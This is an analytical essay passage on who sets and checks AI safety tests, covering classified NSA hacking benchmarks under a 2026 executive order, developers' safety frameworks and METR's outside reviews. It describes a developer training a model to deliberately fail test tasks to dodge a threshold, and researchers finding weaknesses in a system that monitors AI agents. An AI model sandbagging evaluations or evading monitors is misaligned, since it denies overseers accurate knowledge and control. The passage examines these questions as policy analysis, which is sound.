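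The public could check very little of this. Two rival companies reported similar findings, which makes a mistake or a publicity stunt less likely. Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the discovery was new and valid. His support is useful, but the centre is part of GCHQ, which has the same conflict of interest as the NSA. The cryptographers who reviewed Anthropic's paper in November had no comparable published paper to review in December.

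The companies had good reason to withhold their methods, because publishing them could help attackers before everyone had switched. They could still have offered two kinds of evidence that the joint statement lacks. If the attacks work on reduced versions of an algorithm, a company could break test keys made by outsiders. It could also publish the hash of a dated description of its methods, so that people could later confirm what it had known and when.

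The NSA's advice is some evidence of good faith, because an agency that cared only about interception would have wanted people to keep using weak cryptography. But two companies already knew about the weaknesses and others might soon find them, so the agency could not have counted on being the only one to exploit them. The advice also moves users towards standards that the NSA helped NIST assess.

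People can inspect those standards, along with years of published attempts to break them. They can also add ML-KEM to their existing elliptic curve instead of replacing it, so they don't have to decide how far they trust the NSA before switching. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, one of the cryptographers who assessed Anthropic's November paper, recommends such hybrids. If the undisclosed weaknesses affect elliptic curves, a hybrid's users will be relying on ML-KEM alone, as the NSA's own systems may already be doing.

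## AI tests set by national security agencies

Someone who doubts the NSA's confidence in ML-KEM can combine it with elliptic-curve cryptography, but there is no equivalent precaution against a bad AI test. Since June 2026, the NSA's director has been responsible for deciding, based on classified tests, which AI models are so good at hacking that the government wants to see them before release.

### How an AI safety standard differs from a cipher

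A cipher standard describes a calculation, so any two products that carry it out correctly produce the same output. An AI safety standard instead describes tests, a threshold, and the precautions that apply to a model that reaches the threshold. For example, testers might give a model tasks such as breaking into a copy of a company's network, count how many it completes, and recommend a restricted release if it completes enough of them.

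Users of the AES cipher rely on a precise claim, that finding a 128-bit key takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. Nobody has proved this, but a single much faster attack would refute it. The claim that an AI model is safe to release because it scored below a threshold on a test is harder to confirm or refute. A model that fails a task today may succeed with better tools or extra training, so a low score doesn't show that it lacks the ability.

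Chance also affects whether a model reaches a threshold. If a test has 40 separate tasks and the threshold is 24 solved, a model that solves such tasks half the time will reach it in about 13% of runs, so repeating the test could change the model's status.

AES has stayed the same since 2001, but AI thresholds become outdated quickly. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) gives the example of thresholds based on the computing used in training. California's SB 1047 bill set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and the EU's AI Act at 10²⁵. Developers can calculate this figure before training starts. But more efficient methods let them build an equally capable model with less computing, and a small amount of further training can add abilities without crossing the threshold. Testing what a model can do avoids this problem, but testers have to write harder tasks as models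 improve.

A bad AI test does a different kind of harm from Dual EC, whose weakness helped only someone who knew a secret number. If the testers overlook an important kind of attack or set the threshold for danger too high, a dangerous model goes on sale without precautions and anyone can misuse it. If they set the threshold too low, they delay a model that people could have used safely.

### Executive Order 14409

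In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, the company held the model back and gave a preview to 150 organisations involved in cyber defence so that they could repair flaws before attackers found them. In May President Trump rejected a draft order that would have given the government 90 days with new models, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. On 2 June he signed a version that gave it 30 days.

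Section 3 of the order, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up this process:

1. The NSA, the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified benchmarking process to measure how good AI models are at hacking.
2. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides what counts as a "covered frontier model".
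3. A developer that chooses to take part gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together select those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30-day period ends when the partners get the model, so the public may wait longer. The tests cover only hacking, and the order provides no similar tests for other dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

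The order also reverses the division of labour that Congress set for civilian cryptography in 1987, when it put NIST in charge and told it to take advice from the NSA. Under the order, the NSA makes the decisions on covered models, and the order calls for consultation with NIST and other bodies.

Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute think tank, objected that a developer who declines to hand over a model still cannot refuse the label. He is right about the order's wording. In practice, the NSA can hardly test an unreleased model without the developer's help, but it can test any model once it is on sale.

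### Is the scheme voluntary?

Under a clause at the end of section 3, officials cannot treat that section as authority for mandatory licensing, but they can still use other laws. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from the public. According to De Mooy, the shutdown lasted nineteen days. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners, and it waited until July for approval of a wider launch.

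*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that these steps amount to licensing without authority from Congress. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had already reached much the same conclusion in June.

The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. OpenAI also agreed to the government's request, and no public order compelled it. But OpenAI had just watched officials take a competitor's models off the market, so its choice was not very free. In December, VandeHei reported for Axios (*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, 2026) that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, and that the NSA sometimes slowed unreleased ones. The report does not name the models, so outsiders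 cannot judge whether the agency had good reason.

### CAISI stops publishing

Until the order, the government's main tester of AI models was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian unit within NIST that began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. Developers often gave it versions of their models with weaker safeguards so that its staff could look for dangers. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* notes that CAISI's agreements with companies also allowed testing in classified environments. CAISI could therefore have kept sensitive tests secret while publishing its other findings.

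Within about a week of the order, White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report based on unnamed sources and reprinted by the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The sources said the officials included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and that the halt would last while the government implemented the order. White House officials had also made CAISI take down an announcement of its agreements with Microsoft, Google and xAI. CAISI continued testing models for other agencies. OpenAI, whose models it tests, wanted it to have more resources and responsibility.

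The stated reason for the halt should have expired on 1 August, when the order's 60-day deadline passed. But CAISI was still not publishing assessments in November, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. By then the center had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), to match the president's preferred term for AI. It had no permanent director and a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's.

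Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the tech industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre prominence and money. Both may happen, but the critics' concern is more serious for anyone who wants to rely on the findings. NIST's managers have overridden their own experts before, over digital signatures. An informal reporting line makes such pressure harder for outsiders to see because it may leave few records.

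CAISSI still publishes some material. In October the NSA (2026) joined it and other agencies in issuing public advice on how organisations should prepare for AI incidents. Such advice is useful, but it doesn't include information on how particular models performed.

### The unpublished framework

The government finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline but decided not to release it. CBS News (2026) reported in September that it was still unpublished. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* quotes a White House spokesperson as saying that officials would not "broadcast" material to everyone just because it was unclassified. This suggests that the government is withholding more than classification requires.

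Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. Allen (2026), writing for the group in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, explains that it also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the scheme had. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides reached an agreement in September, but that the administration still declined to produce the key documents.

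The refusal came on 30 October. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's list of what it had found:

| Records withheld in full | Pages | Grounds the government gave |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, and privileged government communications |
| A draft executive order from May | 7 | Privileged government communications |
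| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners | 46 | National security, the same cybersecurity law, and confidential business information |

The government has a reasonable case for withholding the messages. It says the partner names come from companies' confidential customer lists, and a list of organisations with early access to a powerful hacking tool would interest anyone who wanted to steal the tool. Its refusal to release any part of the framework is harder to accept, because the order had already made the framework's main terms public. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's grounds.

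Some details have come out anyway. In August the White House told developers that it would not test models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026). This choice is debatable because a developer cannot recall a model once people have copied it. There may be a good reason, such as the difficulty of giving early access to software that anyone will soon be able to alter, but critics haven't seen the explanation and so cannot respond to it.

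### Why keep the tests secret?

Hickok (2026), a critic of classification, grants in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that a secret benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. A realistic hacking test may also contain a working method of attack that criminals could copy.

Developers could also train their models for a published test. Companies normally do this to raise their scores, but here they might want to lower them. Suppose a model can complete 70 of 100 tasks and the threshold is 60. A developer with a copy of the tasks could train the model to fail 15 of those 70. The model would then score 55 and avoid the label, although it would be almost as good at hacking as before.

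These are good reasons for hiding the tasks, but not for hiding who takes part, how long reviews last or how they end. Hickok points out that the order requires no unclassified report to Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Small companies and academics cannot find out where the threshold is or whether the NSA applies it consistently. Even at a participating developer, staff without security clearances may not know. Hickok also expects few foreign governments to trust the NSA to certify AI systems for them.

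The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch mistakes. A second team of testers could easily notice, for example, when a result on a test with few tasks was due to luck. The federation proposes using assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, that already have secure buildings and suitable staff. These centres take no money from AI developers, and the agencies would still make the final decision.

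This would be a clear improvement, but the centres work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would be independent of the companies but not of the government, and the public would have to accept their verdict without being able to check it, as with the Skipjack review in 1993.

Secrecy can also lead to suspicions of favouritism. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute warned that officials could use their say over trusted partners against companies in conflict with the administration (Tom's Hardware, *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*). The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company had sued. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving one political party early access to a model before an election and refusing it to the other. There is no evidence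 that this has happened, but the government can't easily disprove it while the list and the criteria are secret.

Semafor offers a less sinister explanation, that there is not much to hide yet because the science of testing AI is immature and private companies know more about it than the government does. If so, that is a reason for more outside review, since experienced testers could tell the government what it had missed.

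### Publishing the method but not the tasks

Testers can replace a task in an AI test if it leaks, much as a cipher's users can replace a leaked key, though writing a good hacking task takes far more work than generating a random number. Outsiders need to see the rules for running and scoring the test to find mistakes in them, much as they need to see how a cipher works to find its flaws.

De Mooy suggests export controls as a precedent. For decades the US government published thresholds for products such as encryption and computing hardware so companies could work out their obligations, while keeping its assessment methods classified. De Mooy would do the same for AI, publishing the kinds of capability that trigger a review. Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* also argues for narrowly restricting dangerous details and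 publishing the definitions and criteria.

Export rules are a flawed precedent because they also led ETSI to weaken the TEA1 radio cipher without telling buyers. Rules about what triggers a review are not enough unless the government also publishes the outcome.

For an AI test, the choices might look like this:

| Part of the test | What outsiders could do with it | Risk of publishing it |
|---|---|---|
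| Kinds of attack covered | Point out missing ones | An adversary learns about general gaps |
| Number of tasks and attempts, and scoring rules | Judge how far luck affects the result | Small |
| Threshold | Predict whether a model will be covered | A developer may aim just below it |
| Individual tasks | Repeat the test | Developers can train for them, and criminals can copy the attacks |
| Length and outcome of each review | Compare how the government treats different companies | A restriction may draw attention to a dangerous model |

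Only the fourth row gives a strong reason for secrecy. NIST has already taken a similar approach to its tasks. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST's AI Technology Evaluation uses exclusive data to grade models.

The NSA could also let outsiders check its secret tasks later. Before testing any models, it could publish the hash of a file containing the tasks, the scoring rules and the threshold. When the tasks became too easy to be useful, it could release the file along with the scores. Anyone could then confirm that the agency had not changed the test to suit a company. This would not show that the test had been good at the time, and the agency would have to remove any attacks that still worked.

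De Mooy proposes a fixed list of possible decisions, written reasons for the developer, a right of appeal and yearly public statistics. Under this proposal, if the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model unless officials named a law that allowed them to stop it. De Mooy argues that without such rules the process depends on relationships with officials, who get replaced. In November the White House replaced Cairncross, who had put the order into effect, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*.

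The agencies have shown that they can announce a conclusion while withholding the details. The NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director assessed the threat in their joint statement of 2 December on AI and cryptography without saying which systems were affected, as The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) notes. They could report on their reviews of AI models in the same way.

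### The NSA as tester and user

The NSA wants to use the models as well as test them. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported in August on a speech by the agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba. According to ExecutiveGov, Kosiba linked the talks with developers to the voluntary testing scheme and said that rapid improvements in AI were pushing the agency to acquire and use it faster. Under a separate directive in June, defence and intelligence agencies were to get the most capable models to their staff quickly.

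A model that finds unknown flaws in software is useful for both parts of the NSA's mission. The agency can report a flaw so that the manufacturer fixes it, or keep it secret and use it to break into other people's computers. Semafor considers the head start the real purpose of early access and says it could be valuable for both attack and defence.

This conflict of interest resembles the one in cryptography, but the NSA's incentives are different. It stood to gain from other people relying on Dual EC, a bad standard, whereas with AI it gains from having a good model before other people do. For up to 30 days, the agency may have a hacking tool that most defenders lack, which gives it a reason to label too many models as covered. Doing so delays products and favours the chosen partners, but it doesn't leave the public relying on a secretly weakened system.

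The advantage would also be short and incomplete, because the developer has the model throughout and could use it to find the same flaws. The order also provides for defense through a clearinghouse in which the Treasury, the NSA, CISA and industry find flaws and coordinate repairs. The order requires "appropriate" limits on how the government uses the models it receives but does not specify them. If the framework forbids the NSA from using a model for attacks during the review, publishing that rule would address much of the concern without revealing anything about the tests.

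The conflict is closer to the old one when the models are good at cryptography. According to VandeHei, companies were asked to pause such work partly out of worry that China might steal it. That worry is reasonable, since stolen results could expose American communications. But an agency that reads other countries' messages also gains when outside researchers stop finding weaknesses it may already know about. The agency's call to adopt post-quantum standards is evidence against that motive, though outsiders cannot tell how it weighed the two interests.

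VandeHei describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the best models and handle an encryption crisis. If so, excluding it would make the tests worse. But there is no alternative partly because CAISI lacks money, which the government could provide. NIST addressed a similar gap after Dual EC by hiring more cryptographers.

### Open work in Britain

Britain's AI Security Institute, which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is part of the government's science department, not GCHQ. It tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers, including one with Microsoft, according to Reuters. In 2024 it released Inspect, the software it uses to run its tests, so that anyone could use or criticise it.

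Later that year, the institute and its American counterpart published a joint report on OpenAI's o1 model, which they had tested before release. To test the model's hacking ability, the British team used both public challenges and private ones it had written itself, and the report gave o1's success rates alongside those of other models. Outsiders could repeat the public challenges to check the results. They had to take the institute's word for the private ones, but would have some reason to trust those results if the public ones held up.

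The institute cannot order a company to hold back a model. It depends on companies for access, and may also depend on the US government. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear whether the American framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the framework, whose tests are secret, could cut off one of the few public sources of independent results.

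An intelligence agency has also helped write an AI standard in public. In November 2023, the National Cyber Security Centre, the defensive arm of GCHQ, published guidelines on building secure AI systems with CISA and agencies from more than a dozen other countries. The NSA also signed them. The British government drew on the guidelines for a draft code of practice and asked the public to comment in 2024. It then took the code to ETSI, which published a technical specification based on it in 2025 and later turned the specification into a European standard.

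ETSI's AI security standard has 13 principles, covering everything from a system's design to the disposal of its data. Among other things, developers have to assess threats, protect their training data, test systems before release and monitor them for odd behaviour afterwards. They also have to publish hashes of the model components they share, so that recipients can detect tampering. Anyone can download the standard for free, whereas ETSI kept its TETRA ciphers secret for decades.

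The standard tells developers how to protect AI systems from attackers and does not measure whether a model is itself dangerous, so ETSI could publish it without revealing test tasks. Its requirements are general, and a company could satisfy some of them on paper without being much safer. GCHQ has the same conflict of interest in AI security as in cryptography, because it may want to break into foreign AI systems. It could have gained by leaving out an important precaution, but readers can compare the standard with the attacks researchers have published and ask why something is missing.

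## AI safety standards written by developers

For the most capable AI models, the detailed rules on whether a model is too dangerous to use come largely from the companies that sell these models. ETSI's AI security standard does not address that question. Each of the big developers has a safety framework, where it sets out which AI capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers that have since published one.

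### How a framework works

The threats covered by Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) include a model helping people make chemical or biological weapons. A model reaches the first threshold if it could significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic's staff test the model and judge whether it could. If they decide it could, the company promises to block dangerous requests with filters, control who is exempt from the filters, reward people who find ways around them, and secure the model against theft.

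Anthropic is much vaguer about its tests. Since 2024 it has asked staff to argue that a model is safe enough instead of running a fixed list of tests, because its best tests kept changing. Every three to six months they write up the evidence in a risk report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in the draft. The chief executive and an employee called the responsible scaling officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. Anthropic publishes the report with redactions.

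OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. An internal group advises on whether a model has reached a threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient, but the company's leadership decides. Anthropic has no threshold for hacking. Zvi Mowshowitz finds this odd in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 report. It is odd, since Anthropic had held back its Mythos model for being so good at hacking.

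Google DeepMind follows Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which also sets capability levels. In April, Google raised its security standard for models that people could misuse, adding protection against insiders and well-funded groups outside government. Anthropic had narrowed its corresponding standard in May 2025, excluding sophisticated insiders because few employees could steal a model. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April changes, calls them an improvement overall but finds the new section on governance thin. Google still relies mainly on its own judgement.

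### Why self-interest matters

The case against trusting these frameworks resembles the case against the NSA's standards:

1. The developer makes money by selling the model.
2. It sets the thresholds and chooses the tests.
3. It runs the tests and decides what the results mean.
4. It can rewrite the framework.
5. So its finding that a model is safe enough is weak evidence that the model is.

A developer benefits if its staff underestimate a danger, and they can do that without being dishonest, by being optimistic when a launch is due. Nobody suspects a developer of wanting its models to help terrorists, as people suspected the NSA of wanting a flaw in Dual EC.

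Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in November 2026 at a valuation of up to $1.02 trillion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). It also had $70.7 billion in purchases and leases to pay for within a year, nearly all for computing. A long pause would leave it with those bills and less to sell. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, is meant to counter such financial pressure. But the seven founders would together control 50.1% of shareholder votes, and Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the share-offering documents as letting them overrule the trust with the employees' help.

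Developers revise their own frameworks. By July 2026 Anthropic was on its ninth version in under three years. According to its changelog (Anthropic, 2026), the company admitted in 2024 that it had finished a round of tests three days late, and it then lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six. Its explanation, that rushed tests are worse, is reasonable. Still, most regulated businesses have less freedom to extend a deadline they have missed.

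Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes a less visible change. In 2023 Anthropic promised that by the time a model reached one level of safeguards, it would have defined the next level, including the warning signs that a model was approaching it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had published thresholds for the next level but not the detailed warning signs. A spokesperson said an October 2024 revision had replaced the promise.

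The argument faces four replies. The first two are that developers know their models best and can update a framework far faster than a legislature can pass a law. Both are true, and some updates have tightened the rules. In April 2026, for instance, Anthropic gave its trust the power to demand an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. But a developer can miss things. In August, Anthropic disclosed that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in its filters, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

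Reputation also gives developers a reason to be careful, since a company whose model caused a disaster would lose customers. This works best for harms that people can quickly trace to one model. Legal liability is a stronger check on false statements, especially those made to investors. But because companies can be punished for breaking promises or misreporting facts, a cautious lawyer may tell them to promise less. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals that it says are "not hard commitments".

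Anthropic itself accepts much of the argument. It says in its policy that, ideally, third parties would decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems and whether that case is good enough.

### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Before February 2026, Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed it to release or store a model only if the model was well short of the next threshold or the required safeguards were in place.

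The rewrite of 24 February removed that promise. Anthropic now separates the precautions it plans to take by itself from those it recommends to the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. It argues that if one careful company stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

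The reasoning is plausible, but every developer can use it, and some will use it about Anthropic. Fortune (2025) reported in April that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. If each company's limits depend on what the others do, a single careless release can loosen everyone's limits.

Anthropic kept two conditional promises to delay. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automating AI research:

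| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, with clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good |
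| Competitors are close behind and at least one cannot make the argument | No promise to delay |

The last row follows from the other two and describes the situation Anthropic said was likely. The company adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. That may be sincere, but outsiders could never show that the company had failed to consider a pause.

### METR and the research threshold

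Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has had the most outside scrutiny. A model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic can "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause.

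Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. If developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and use it three times as efficiently, the yearly gain is ninefold. At double the rate, it would be 81-fold (9 × 9). Anthropic chose this threshold because AI that speeds up its own development could bring on all the other dangers very quickly.

In its February risk report, Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the report's section on automated research and thought the section did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's reasons included the small sample and its own earlier research, which had shown that people answer such questions badly. Anthropic's next report, in August, still rated this risk "low". According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company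 said that AI had made its research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast.

METR's staff then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its researchers. They published their assessment on 5 November. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports these estimates:

| Estimate | Basis | Speed compared with before |
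|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, in the technical report on its Haiku 5.5 model | Test scores, without the newest internal models | 1.7 times |
| METR | Test scores, including unreleased models | 1.9 times (range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's overall judgement | All the evidence on well-specified tasks | About 2 times (range 1.3 to 3) |

METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it was very unsure of that number. If the number is right and the pace has doubled, then without AI Anthropic would have been moving only about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which staff said they were about 12 times as productive with the newest model, because faster individuals do not make a whole company faster by the same amount.

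Both of METR's ranges include 2, so its numbers don't settle whether the pace had doubled. Outsiders can't do much to narrow the ranges, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence that had been most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports the reply of Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

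That is a real danger, and it is much like the reason for keeping hacking tasks secret. Avoiding it also serves Anthropic's commercial interest. Redaction on this scale was new, at least for METR's broader risk assessments. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined four companies, states that it left out nothing important to its conclusions, apart from a few exceptions noted in the text.

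Readers of the November assessment are therefore in a similar position to readers of the Skipjack review in 1993, who had to rely on five experts with access to a secret cipher. METR's report is better evidence in some ways, because its staff had eleven weeks instead of five and could disclose which conclusions rested on redacted material. METR also disagreed with the company publicly, saying in a separate review published the same day that Anthropic's August report had understated the acceleration.

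METR depends partly on the companies it assesses. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its reviews, but developers give it free access to their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. A developer that disliked a review could refuse to allow the next one.

### Anthropic says it has met the threshold

Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought after reading the assessment that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, and said it was not relying on its observations of current models.

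The words "observe or expect" allow this. They also let Anthropic agree with METR that the threshold was met without agreeing that the doubling had already happened. METR's range was wide, so that position may accurately reflect the evidence. The company's public position had still moved a long way since August. METR's contribution to that change is hard to judge, because McCandlish had already promised a company report on the same question. Investors may also have mattered, since a company can be sued for leaving an important risk out of such a filing.

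Anthropic revised the threshold twice in 2026 before declaring it met. In July it decided not to count cases in which AI greatly speeds up research but overall progress stays level because something else is slowing down. That made the threshold harder to reach, and a month later a report found it unmet. The company says it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which is difficult to define. Nothing suggests a worse motive, but readers have no way to rule one out.

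If a model meets the threshold, Anthropic does not have to stop, but outside review becomes stricter. If the company redacts so much of the model's risk report that readers can't judge its conclusions, it must now show almost the full text to an outside reviewer and ask for public comments within 30 days. Anthropic also plans to log all critical work on AI development and search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems.

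### Staff and critics

Outside reviewers depend heavily on what a developer's employees tell them. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported that the company accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information. The three rejected the accusation and said OpenAI was putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but he considered that communication part of his job. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns.

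Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the messages. A company is entitled to protect its secrets, and OpenAI did not cut METR off. According to METR's *Updates*, on 22 October METR published the results of a three-week attempt, with a researcher from another organisation, to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. They found several new weaknesses. But the researchers said in a letter that they feared the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. The dismissals could have that effect even if OpenAI acted properly, because employees now have a reason to be careful about how frankly they answer METR's questions.

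Anthropic's policy lets staff report breaches anonymously and promises to protect them from retaliation. It also bars contracts that would stop former employees from raising safety concerns. These protections are useful only if the company honours them.

On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accused Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning others against it, and the organisers also pointed to the company's dropped promise to pause. By their count, the statement had more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signers included both safety researchers and people who want AI to develop faster, so they are unlikely to have all meant the same thing by signing.

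Anthropic's own policy confirms that it dropped the promise, and METR's assessment supports the claim that it is speeding up. A list of signatures is not evidence that a model is dangerous, and whether these changes make Anthropic unsafe depends on whether a careful developer does more good by staying in the race, as Anthropic believes. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the whole industry to slow down. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the idea, while President Trump and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia did not. Mowshowitz interprets the share-offering documents to mean that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators whether or not other developers do, but will slow down only if they do too.

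### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, by Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's former chief AI officer, lists the commitments as internal security controls, independent safety evaluations and oversight by company boards. Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

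The companies' deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the deadline for finishing the standards. Financial auditors work from extensive rules written by others, but Anthropic says that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for outside reviews of its risk reports.

The Accord encourages the companies to meet regularly to set standards. Nguyen expects them to form a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that writes and enforces rules for its own members. He warns that nobody will trust standards that the six companies write alone. He thinks that on their own they would measure automated research, dangerous skills such as hacking, and how well people can control the models, but might neglect harms such as leaks of personal information.

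The usual model for such a body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. It has thousands of members and a board that includes public representatives, so a few firms can't easily control it. An AI body with only six member companies would need other kinds of members. Nguyen would admit government laboratories, public-interest groups, and hospitals and banks that use AI. If the companies rejected their advice, these members could say so publicly or appeal to a government overseer.

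Jay Clayton, whom Trump has put in charge of AI policy, might not reassure everyone as an overseer. He has relevant experience, having chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises the stockbrokers' body, but he is now Director of National Intelligence and so oversees the NSA among other agencies. The companies also know more than the public about what the government wants. According to Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), officials went over their unpublished testing framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others in August.

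Under the Accord, the companies hire the auditors. They would normally pay them too, and could choose different ones the next year, so an auditor who wants to keep the work has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this for its own reviewers by barring them from having a financial interest in the company. It also rules out teams whose income, reputation and success depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies, but that rule would still allow a firm that earned half its income from them.

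METR avoids fees by relying on donors, who committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. That would pay for many reviews, but donors can lose interest, and they cannot make a developer give reviewers access to its files. Another solution would be for the six companies to pay into a common fund and let someone else assign the auditors, so that no company could reward a lenient one.

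### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has also drafted legislation. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential AI bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already in Congress, The Next Web reported. Anthropic's bill would not require model evaluators to have a licence. To block a model, the government would have to convince a court that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. The bill would also override some state laws.

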